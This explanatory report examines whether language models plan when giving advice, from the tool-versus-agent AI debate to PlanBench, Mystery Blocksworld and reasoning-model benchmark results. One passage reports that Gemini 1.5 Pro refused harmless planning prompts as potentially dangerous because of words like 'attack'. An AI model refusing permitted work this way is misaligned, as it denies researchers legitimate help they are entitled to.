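# Do language models plan when they give advice? The empirical evidence

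## Why giving advice might require planning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them for facts and for advice, such as how to get a refund, prepare for an interview, or tell a business partner that the partnership is over. The models usually suggest a course of action, often a sensible one.

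Researchers disagree about how a language model arrives at its advice. The model might work out where different actions would lead and recommend one that leads to the goal, which is roughly what people mean by planning. Or it might reproduce, with some changes, one of the many human-written plans in its training text. Either process could produce the same words. The question is older than language models. It comes from a dispute about whether an AI that only gives advice would be safer than one that acts, in which both sides imagined an adviser that plans.

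### Questions about what to do

A tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit after she moved out might ask a factual question, such as how long the law gives a landlord to return it. The answer is in a statute. She might ask a predictive question, such as whether he will pay if she sends a formal letter threatening to go to court. The answer depends on events that haven't happened, but she has supplied the action herself. Or she might ask a prescriptive question, which asks what to do to bring about a stated goal, such as what she should do to get her deposit back. She supplies only the goal, so the reply has to supply the action.

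Let P(a) be the probability that the tenant recovers her money if she takes action a. Answering a predictive question means finding P(a) for a given a, while answering a prescriptive question means finding an a for which P(a) is high. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the same distinction between asking how many paperclips would result from a given policy and searching for a policy that would produce many.

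Searching for a course of action can take much more work than predicting the outcome of one. If the tenant's course of action has five steps, with twenty options at each, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible courses, and trying them all would mean answering 3.2 million predictive questions. Nobody advises tenants that way. Someone who has read a lot of tenants' handbooks can rely on retrieval, which means recalling plans seen before and adapting them without working out their consequences. Planning means choosing actions, and their order, based on their predicted consequences.

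### Google Maps and the planning Oracle

*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that even an "Oracle", an AI that only answers questions, would need goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what information to acquire and which of all possible responses to give. Yudkowsky was replying to people who wanted to build an Oracle and said it wouldn't need any goals. When someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", this work happens in the background, so you don't feel as if you are pursuing a goal.

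Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) made the idea more definite in an exchange of emails. Holden Karnofsky then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn was a programmer and donor to Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute. The emails began with a two-line program that takes a body of data and one hypothetical action, predicts the result, and prints the prediction. In the terms above, it answers predictive questions. Tallinn objected that somebody could easily connect a "master" program that queried it repeatedly to find the best action. Karnofsky later sent pseudocode with a similar loop built in, which lets the program answer prescriptive questions. The program predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores how well each outcome serves the user's goal, and keeps the action with the best score. It then reports that action to the user, whereas Tallinn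 had feared a program that would carry it out.

Karnofsky called this design "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, which explained why GiveWell had decided not to recommend the institute to donors. One of his reasons was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, as he understood it, considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. It doesn't drive the car, and a user who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another.

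Karnofsky wrote the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. A tool calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D, then tells the user what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions score well. An agent finds A by the same calculation, then carries it out. Karnofsky also suggested, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence inherently involves considering several possible actions and scoring each before executing any. On that view, programmers could keep the scoring, leave out the execution, and get a powerful adviser with no reason to deceive anyone.

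Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, renamed the proposal a "planning Oracle" and objected to the word "all" in the pseudocode, because Google Maps doesn't check all possible routes. If he were designing it, he would start from A* search, a standard method for finding paths through a network of roads. The program keeps a list of partial routes and gives each one the score f = g + h, where g is the length of the route so far and h is an estimate of the distance remaining, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. It always extends the partial route with the lowest f. As long as h never overestimates, the program finds the shortest route. If that takes too long, the designer can multiply h by a weight w greater than 1. The program then finishes sooner, but its route is guaranteed only to be at most w times as long as the shortest one. The route it returns now depends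 on the algorithm as well as on the roads and the user's wishes.

Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube, where planning is much harder than prediction. Anyone can compute exactly what a given sequence of twists does to a cube, but finding a short sequence that solves it is difficult. By his account, it took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least twenty moves, then fifteen more to produce a program that solves every position in at most twenty.

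Yudkowsky counted four components in Karnofsky's design that nobody had explained how to build. The machine would have to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict the consequences of actions, select a good plan without trying every option, and explain that plan to a person. He thought the explanation was a real difficulty too. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations.

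In the comments, Karnofsky suggested that a program could print its plan and answer questions about the plan's effects by some fixed procedure, with no goal driving the explanation. Yudkowsky answered that every action has a huge number of effects, and that someone who asks about them means the ones they care about. In his example, one of two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house destroys her music collection, and a system with no grasp of what people value might not list that as an effect. He added that human brains may well rely on reasoning about consequences just to hold a conversation, even though talking doesn't feel like that.

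They disagreed about safety and about how hard such a machine would be to build, but they agreed that a machine good at telling people what to do would contain something that evaluates possible actions. Later writers kept that assumption. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that an intelligent tool will have search processes and planners built in. He adds that the worry seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a blog post that recounts a conversation about AI risk, one speaker says the danger lies in the difficulty of searching for a powerful plan, whoever carries it out. The other speaker takes this to include an oracle that only outputs plans.

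### The argument in three premises

Applied to the language models that people now ask for advice, the reasoning comes to this:

1. A good answer to a prescriptive question names actions that lead to the goal.
2. Finding such actions in a new situation requires evaluating possible actions by their consequences.
3. Current systems give good answers to prescriptive questions in new situations.

Conclusion: current systems plan.

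Premise 1 is close to a definition. A well-written reply is not good advice in this sense if it leaves the tenant without her deposit. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed on premise 2, which has to include the word "new" because a remembered answer would be enough in a familiar situation. It's not obvious how new the situation must be. For example, few handbooks cover the whole problem of a tenant whose landlord has died and whose letting agent has gone bankrupt, but plenty cover each half. Premise 3 is a claim about performance, which researchers can test by giving systems problems and marking the answers.

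The argument uses a model's output to draw a conclusion about what happens inside the model. Whether that inference is valid depends on how language models produce their answers and on what "plan" means, since researchers use the word for at least four different things.

### Four things that researchers call planning

"The system can plan" often means only that the system produces valid plans. A valid plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, with each action possible when its turn comes. For a route, this means that every road connects to the next, every turn is legal, and the last road reaches the destination. This test depends only on the output. A drawer of printed directions, with one sheet for every pair of addresses in town, would pass it, even though the drawer only stores routes that someone compared and computed earlier.

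A system may also prepare for a later output, letting what it is going to produce shape what it produces now. A satellite navigation device tells the driver to keep left because its next instruction, in half a mile, will be to take an exit on the left. Language researchers look for the same thing in text, where a word near the end of a line might influence the words leading up to it. In latent planning, a network's internal representation of a later word or idea both causes that word and shapes the words before it. Preparation doesn't require choosing between alternatives. A navigation device can follow a stored route, working out each lane instruction from the next turn, without ever comparing it with other routes.

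Karnofsky had in mind a system that compares possible futures. For example, it computes what would follow from taking the motorway or the old bridge, then uses the results to choose between them. Researchers use the term lookahead when a system computes what would follow from a possible action and uses the result to choose its present one. They use the term search when a system generates several courses of action, evaluates them and keeps the best. Neither guarantees a valid plan. A navigation program with last year's map can compare forty routes and still send the driver to a bridge that no longer exists.

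Planning can also take place in written text. A passenger with a notepad might write that the motorway takes forty minutes but has roadworks, that the old bridge takes thirty-five, and that the bridge is therefore better. Google Maps makes comparisons like this without writing them out, so the absence of a written comparison doesn't rule out planning. A written comparison can also be misleading, because the passenger may have chosen the bridge before writing anything, perhaps for the view, and included the motorway only for appearances, in which case the comparison had no effect on her choice.

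A model can produce valid plans, prepare what it will write, or weigh alternatives without doing the others, so an experiment on one may not test the rest. A high score on a planning test is evidence of valid plans. If a model settles on a rhyme before it writes the line, that is evidence of preparation, but the model may never have weighed a second rhyme.

### How a language model produces an answer

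An engineer at Google can read the code for Google Maps to find out whether it compares routes. Karnofsky had assumed that more capable systems would be similarly transparent, but by 2016 he had changed his mind. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) seemed to make such transparency extremely hard to achieve. Language models are built with deep learning, and no line of their code can be identified as the planner.

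A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is the text so far, such as the tenant's question about her deposit. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates every token's list from that list and the lists of the tokens before it. The network then turns the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "You should first", this might be 30 percent for "write" and 12 percent for "check". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass and yields one token, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred forward passes.

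The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training the network. They show it an enormous body of text and adjust the numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far and xₜ₊₁ is the next one. Further training then favours answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. Nobody writes a loop over possible actions, like the one in Karnofsky's pseudocode, at any stage. Training might still have produced a computation that does the same thing, because it favours whatever computation improves the predictions, and many of the people who wrote the text were planning as they wrote.

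Producing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning, since people also speak one word at a time. The fixed number of layers in each forward pass is a more serious limit, because it restricts how many calculations can follow one another before the model produces a token. A chain of thought, which is text the model writes before its answer, loosens this limit. Each token in it becomes input to the next forward pass, so the text can hold intermediate results. A model might write out three things the tenant could do, with an objection to each, and only then give its advice.

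Developers now train some models to work this way. These reasoning models are language models that have learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check or another model grades them, and training makes the kind of text that led to good grades more probable. A language model could therefore plan in the network's internal activity or in the text it writes before the answer. Each calls for its own experiments, because anyone can read the text, though it's unclear how far to trust it, while the internal activity consists of lists of numbers.

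### Probes and interventions

Suppose researchers train a network to give driving directions, one turn at a time, in a town with a north bridge and a south bridge. They want to know whether, when the network gives the first turn, it already represents which bridge the route will cross ten turns later.

One way to find out is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The researchers run the network on several thousand trips, record the list of numbers h at the moment of the first turn, and label each trip with the bridge it eventually used. They train the probe on most of these trips and test it on the rest. In its simplest form, the probe computes a weighted sum w·h + b and converts it into a probability for "north bridge". If it predicts the right bridge for 95 out of 100 test trips, when guessing would be right for about 50,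 then h contains information about which bridge the trip will use.

The probe may be able to predict the bridge from h even if the network doesn't represent the bridge. Perhaps nearly every trip that starts in the north of town uses the north bridge. The starting address is in the network's input, and if h retains traces of it, the probe can learn to guess the bridge from the address. Researchers guard against this by training a second probe on the input alone, or on the activity of an untrained network, and checking how much better the original probe does.

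Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the network. The network might never use it, in which case changing that information would not change the advice.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to do a causal intervention, which means changing the network's internal activity and observing how its output changes. They might take a trip that would have used the north bridge and, at the first turn, replace part of h with the corresponding numbers from a trip that used the south bridge. Or they might subtract a multiple of the probe's weights, so that h becomes h − αw, which moves the activity away from "north" and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. If the first turn now heads for the south bridge and the later turns cross it, then the activity they changed was helping to determine the route. They also need to test random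 changes of the same size, because a large enough change will alter the output of almost any network, and a route that just stops making sense isn't evidence that the network used the information. A negative result is harder to interpret, since the network may also hold the information somewhere the researchers didn't change.

A successful intervention of this kind would show that the network prepares for a later output, but not that it compared the two bridges. A network that always picks the same bridge and then steers towards it would respond in the same way. To show a comparison, the researchers would have to find where the network represents how long each crossing would take, increase the time for the bridge it was about to choose, and see whether the first turn changes to one that leads to the other bridge.

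## Planning benchmarks and the case that models only retrieve plans

Producing valid plans is the easiest kind of planning to test, because a researcher can check a plan without knowing how the model arrived at it. But advice to a tenant is still hard to check, because nobody can rerun the dispute with her landlord to see whether a different letter would have worked. Researchers have therefore borrowed problems from automated planning, a branch of AI in which a computer can check every answer. The language models of 2023 and 2024 did poorly on these problems, and far worse when researchers changed only the names in them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, concluded that the models were retrieving plans.

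### Classical planning problems

In classical planning, one agent acts in a fully known world where every action has fixed effects. A problem consists of some objects, an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is the set of facts, such as "block C is on block A", that are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

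Planning researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A favourite example is Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves blocks around a table. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. The action stack(x, y), which puts block x on block y, has this definition:

- Preconditions: the hand is holding x, and y is clear (nothing is on top of it).
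- Facts it makes true: x is on y, x is clear, and the hand is empty.
- Facts it makes false: the hand is holding x, and y is clear.

Each action a has a set of preconditions pre(a), a set add(a) of facts it makes true and a set del(a) of facts it makes false. The agent can take action a in state s only if s contains everything in pre(a), and doing so produces the new state s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

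A program called a validator checks whether a plan is valid. It starts from the initial state and, for each action in order, checks the preconditions and updates the facts. It then checks whether the goal facts are true at the end. It doesn't compare the plan with a reference answer, so an inefficient plan passes if it reaches the goal.

### A problem with three blocks

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, B in the middle and A on top, which can be reached in six actions.

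| Step | Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put C down | All three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and completing one before starting the other can mean having to undo it. Someone who starts with "A on B" will take C off A, put it on the table, and stack A on B. But B still has to go on C, and the hand can't lift B until it has taken A off again.

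Starting with "B on C" causes a different problem. B and C are both clear, so stacking B on C takes only two actions. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower of three. To free A, the hand must remove B and then C, so the first two actions were wasted. Whichever goal is achieved first, the shortest way to finish from there brings the total to ten actions.

Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in the 1970s. The first two actions of the six-action plan achieve neither part of the goal. They are useful only because they make later steps possible, so a solver that scores each action by whether it immediately achieves part of the goal has no basis for choosing them.

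### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), from Kambhampati's group, turned problems like this into a test for language models. It uses Blocksworld and Logistics, two domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. A program generates random problems and translates each from PDDL into English. The prompt explains the rules, usually gives one solved example, and ends with a new problem. Another program translates the model's answer back into PDDL for the validator. The main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks.

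PlanBench has eight types of task. In two, the model has to produce a plan, and in one of these the plan must be optimal. In the other six, the model has to judge whether a given plan works, predict the state after a sequence of actions, recognise a goal in a different form, reuse part of an earlier plan, replan after an unexpected change, or apply a pattern from the example to a new problem.

GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, produced valid plans for 206 of the 600 problems, or 34.3 percent. A plan could count as valid even if it included unnecessary actions. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, the goal is to put an orange block on a red one, which takes four actions. The validator accepted GPT-4's six-action plan, which also moved the red block from a blue block to the table unnecessarily.

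On the other tasks, GPT-4 did best when the worked example was the test problem itself with the goal slightly rewritten, so that it could reuse the plan in front of it. It succeeded 76.8 percent of the time when the goal facts were only reordered, but 31.8 percent of the time when it had to predict the state that a sequence of actions would lead to. InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, produced 41 valid plans but made only 4 correct predictions out of 600. We would expect a model that chose actions by working out their consequences to be better than this at stating them. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the model had to describe a whole state, and it might represent enough of a state to choose an action without being able to list all of it.

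PlanBench also contains obfuscated problems, which keep the same structure but replace the usual names with misleading or random words. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". "Province" means that a block is clear, "planet" that it is on the table, and "harmony" that the hand is empty. "C is on A" becomes "object C craves object A". The solution to the three-block problem becomes: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. The prompt still gives every precondition and effect, so it contains all the information a planning program needs.

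### Scores in 2023 and 2024

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a very large gap between models' results on the two versions. This table shows how many of the 600 problems some of the stronger models solved, with and without a solved example in the prompt. None of these models is a reasoning model.

| Model | Plain, no example | Plain, one example | Mystery, no example | Mystery, one example |
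|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored highest on plain Blocksworld, at 62.6 percent. No model reached 5 percent on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 did best there, though it was one of the weaker models on the plain version. Fast Downward, a standard planning program, solved all 600 problems in both versions, in about a quarter of a second each.

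Other ways of getting plans from the models hardly improved the results. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), a prompt that told GPT-4 to write out the state before and after every action raised its score only from 34.3 to 35.6 percent on the plain problems, and from 4.3 to 9 percent on Mystery. Giving it the plain problems in PDDL instead of English, again with one example, lowered its score to 12.5 percent. GPT-3 solved 1 percent with one example in the prompt, and about 20 percent after further training on a separate set of 1,000 solved problems. Fifty people given plain Blocksworld problems did substantially better than the models.

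These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from models without trained reasoning. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved almost all the plain problems in September 2024. The scores still matter here because Kambhampati's explanation of them is still the best-developed case that a language model can suggest sensible actions without planning.

### Approximate retrieval

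Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word from pieces of many texts, and can't be relied on even to reproduce a text it has seen. On this account, the mixing explains both why the output can be new and why it is so often wrong. A plan for five coloured blocks may never have appeared in the training text, but many similar plans have, and a mixture of them will sometimes be valid.

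He compares the problem of detecting this to the job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who were asked it had to think. Now that the question appears in books of interview questions, a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has read one. Language models have been trained on more of these books than any candidate has read, so a correct answer from a model is weaker evidence of reasoning.

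*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) also makes a theoretical argument that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own, because some problems require far more computation than others. This is a good argument about a single forward pass. It is weaker against a model that writes a chain of thought, though the group found in 2024 that prompting models to write out their steps helped little.

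Kambhampati offers an explanation for why so many people thought the models were planning if they weren't. He says a planner needs knowledge of the domain, such as which actions exist, what they require and how people usually go about things. It must also assemble this knowledge into a plan that can be carried out, which means dealing with the ways one step interferes with another. He thinks language models are good at the first part and that readers mistake it for the second. For example, a model asked for a wedding plan can list the venue, the caterer, the invitations and the flowers. A reader who doesn't intend to carry out the plan will find it convincing, without noticing that the caterer needs the guest numbers a week before the replies are due. Kambhampati also cites a news story about travel guidebooks, taken mostly from language model output, that disappointed buyers who expected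 usable plans.

The three-block problem has only four short rules, and nearly all of its difficulty comes from interference, because achieving either part of the goal too early gets in the way of the other. Kambhampati and colleagues report that models produced more workable plans when the researchers relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with each other. We would expect this improvement from a system that retrieves the usual steps without working out how they affect one another, but also from a weak planner, since less interference makes the problem easier. The result therefore doesn't show that models are retrieving plans.

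Obfuscation, which changes the names in a problem, is a more direct test. A planner that works from the preconditions and effects in the prompt should do equally well whatever the names are, as Fast Downward does. But if models retrieve plans, renaming should ruin their performance, because words like "block" and "stack" connect the problem to the relevant training text, and it did. This is more persuasive evidence for retrieval than the low scores on plain Blocksworld, because the test could have shown the retrieval account to be wrong.

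The weakness of the account is that "approximate" is vague enough to fit many results. When further training on solved problems raised GPT-3's score, Kambhampati argued that such training turns planning into a memory task, and so doesn't show that the model can plan. He may be right, but one could say the same about any improvement that comes from practice, including a person's. His standard is also stricter than this report's definition of planning, because he doesn't count spotting a pattern as reasoning unless the system can also establish from first principles that its guess is correct. Under that definition, a tenant's adviser who compares two courses of action and picks the more promising one is planning, even if she can't prove that it will work.

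### Separating suggestions from checks

Kambhampati still sees a role for language models in planning. In LLM-Modulo, a framework his group proposes, the model suggests plans and external programs check them. For a PDDL problem, the checker can be VAL, a standard validator. If a plan fails, the system prompts the model again. The new prompt may state only that the plan is wrong, or it may list one error or all of them. The loop continues until a plan passes or the system reaches a limit. Any plan that passes is valid under the checker's rules, however the model produced it.

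Kambhampati and colleagues report that with up to fifteen rounds of this feedback, performance rose to 82 percent on Blocksworld and 70 percent on Logistics, but reached only about 10 percent on Mystery Blocksworld. A checker that rejects bad plans can't help much if the model almost never produces a good one.

The arrangement resembles the loop in Karnofsky's pseudocode. The system as a whole searches, while the language model may only be retrieving candidate plans. A user couldn't tell from the final plan which component evaluated the candidates. An assistant that calls on other software could therefore give planned advice even if its language model does no planning, so good advice alone doesn't show that the model plans.

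The group also argued that a model can't replace the checker by criticising its own plans. In their experiments with graph colouring, where the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, GPT-4's self-criticism made the results worse. It failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result with models from October 2024. The Google DeepMind team had the model write a plan, then told it to check each action's preconditions in order and write down the resulting state. If the model judged the plan wrong, it tried again using the plan and its own criticism. The validator scored only the final plan and gave the model no feedback. On PlanBench's plain problems, accuracy rose from 49.8 to 89.3 percent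 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 68 to 89.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smaller Gemma-2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

This result counts against the claim that models of that generation couldn't verify plans. The model wrote out the consequences of its proposed actions, and its assessment of them determined whether it kept the plan. That comes close to search as this report defines it. But the researchers supplied the loop, the instructions for checking and solved examples, so the experiment doesn't show that the same models did anything similar when a user simply asked for a plan.

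### Renaming the words a few at a time

Mystery Blocksworld changes all the names at once. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) changed them in steps, replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the predicate and action names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. (A predicate is a property or relation, such as "clear" or "on".) The length of each problem's shortest solution stayed the same. Qwen 2.5-72B wrote the plans, and a program simulated each one to check whether it worked.

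With the original names, 67.5 percent of the plans were valid. The figure fell to 62.5, 47.5 and 37.5 percent at the next three levels, and was 40.0 percent when all the names were meaningless. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more actions that were malformed or impossible at that point in the plan. Every level used the same 40 problems, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the drop.

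The sample is only 40 problems, so 67.5 and 40.0 percent correspond to 27 and 16 valid plans. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 52.0 to 79.9 percent and 26.3 to 55.4 percent, overlap slightly. In a separate test in the appendix, on different problems, the same model solved 30 percent of plain problems and 35 percent of fully renamed ones. Debnath and colleagues say they have no explanation for this.

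Qwen 2.5-72B is also much weaker than the strongest models of October 2026. Alibaba released it in September 2024, and it isn't a reasoning model. The experiment shows that this older model of moderate size depended on familiar names. It included no closed frontier models, and Debnath and colleagues make no claim about them, so the result doesn't show whether the best current systems depend on familiar names too.

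The 40 percent that remained is more than we would expect if the model could find plans only through familiar names. In Mystery Blocksworld, removing those names left very little. Some of the difference may have other causes. These problems had short solutions, the prompt told the model to think step by step, and meaningless tokens may be less distracting than words like "attack". The prompt that Debnath and colleagues print for renamed problems also keeps a comment identifying the domain as a blocks domain, so a model could have recognised it despite the new names. Still, these scores fit a partial dependence on vocabulary better than a total one.

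### Whether obfuscation is a fair test

Mystery Blocksworld is hard to read for reasons that have little to do with planning. Its prompts contain barely grammatical fragments like "province object" and "planet object". The substitute words also have meanings of their own. Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't get results from Gemini 1.5 Pro because it blocked the prompts as potentially dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain". A model might fail because it hasn't understood the question, and that failure wouldn't be evidence about whether it can plan.

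The group's other experiments partly address this. On problems that used random strings, which carry no misleading associations, GPT-4 solved only 12 of 600 with an example and none without. On Mystery problems written in PDDL, which avoids the grammar mistakes, it solved 17 with an example and 3 without. Better English might have helped, but bad English alone doesn't seem to explain the failure.

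Many people would presumably struggle with Mystery Blocksworld too, though the human participants received only plain Blocksworld, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. Struggling with it wouldn't show that a person can't plan. But a patient person would write down easier names for the strange words, and might eventually notice that the problem is about stacking things.

The researchers tried to give GPT-4 the same help. They put a complete dictionary in the prompt, explaining, for example, that "attack object a" means picking up block A from the table, and asked the model to translate the problem, solve it and translate the solution back. Since GPT-4 could solve about a third of the plain problems and was good at translation, it should have solved close to a third of these, but it solved only 10 percent. This is probably the group's best evidence, because the model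 had all the knowledge it needed and only had to combine two things it could already do. A defender of the model can reply that a person does the translation on paper, one step at a time, whereas GPT-4 had no training in using written notes that way. On that account, GPT-4 is a poor planner under these conditions rather than a system that only retrieves plans.

The deeper disagreement is about what a dependence on familiar words would prove. Suppose a model uses what it has learned about blocks, such as that a block in the hand is no longer on the table, to predict the consequences of its actions and choose between them. It would be planning, but it would still fail when the words "block" and "table" are replaced, because its knowledge of consequences is attached to those words. Similarly, a chess player who looks several moves ahead in an ordinary game might do badly if somebody renamed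 the pieces and described the board in code. So the collapse on Mystery Blocksworld shows that the models weren't reliably working from the rules in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether they were retrieving whole plans or planning with knowledge they could reach only through familiar words.

A good score under obfuscation wouldn't settle the question either, since one recipe solves every solvable problem in PlanBench's Blocksworld set without comparing any alternatives. The recipe is to put every block on the table, then build the towers in the goal from the bottom up. A model that had learned to recognise the structure of these problems under any names could follow it and pass. The recipe often takes more actions than necessary, but on the three-block problem it produces the shortest solution, the six actions listed in the table.

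## What reasoning models changed on multi-step problems

In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, Valmeekam and colleagues in Kambhampati's group tested it on PlanBench. They reported that it solved 587 of the 600 plain Blocksworld problems, or 97.8 percent, compared with 376 for the best earlier model. On Mystery Blocksworld, where earlier models had almost always failed, it solved 317, or 52.8 percent. They suspected that Mystery Blocksworld's misleading words might have been in the training text, so they made another version that used random strings as names. The model solved 224 of those problems, or 37.3 percent.

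The names still made a big difference to o1's score, but random strings didn't reduce it to almost nothing, as they had with GPT-4. The group had called earlier models approximate retrievers, but after these results it suggested that OpenAI had trained o1 to be an "approximate reasoner".

o1-preview did much worse on bigger problems. The original problems need at most 16 steps. On 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions take 20 to 40 steps, it solved only 23.6 percent, and most of those needed fewer than 28 steps. The method of putting every block on the table first would have solved all 110, so the model either didn't follow it or lost track partway through. Valmeekam and colleagues also noticed that this early version seemed to have a limit on how much it could write before answering, which may have lowered its score.

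They also gave it 100 problems with no solution, made by adding an impossible requirement to the goal (one example would be A on B and B on A). The model recognised 27 of them as impossible, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote out a full plan that couldn't work for the other 54. With random names it recognised only 16 percent, and it wrongly declared 11.5 percent of the solvable problems impossible. An adviser also needs to recognise when a goal can't be reached. If the tenant's landlord is bankrupt and has spent her deposit, the right answer may be that she can't get it back.

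### Eight domains from a planning competition

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much larger problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The 2026 version of their study uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all, so that models were unlikely to have seen them. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than a thousand steps.

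Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write a program to search for the plan. A validator checked every answer, and any valid plan counted, however long. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The best was Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding any valid plan. They then repeated everything with all the names replaced by random strings.

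This table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain the two strongest model families and Scorpion Maidu solved.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, obfuscated | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 | 29 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 | 23 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
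| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 | 45 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 31 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners, tightening nuts) | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 | 30 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 | 33 |
| Total of 360 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 | 234 |

Older models did far worse. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 20 plain tasks and no obfuscated ones. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, solved 157 plain tasks and 93 obfuscated ones. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training in reasoning probably caused the jump within the GPT family. Whether the text it writes while reasoning produces the solutions is a separate question.

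Gemini leads Scorpion Maidu by only eleven tasks, and that lead depends on the choice of domains. Gemini is 36 tasks ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times. Without those two domains, Scorpion Maidu leads by 181 to 156. Each model also had only one attempt per task, so differences of a few tasks may be chance. For example, Gemini did slightly better on Transport with random names than with ordinary ones, and it's hard to see why random names would help.

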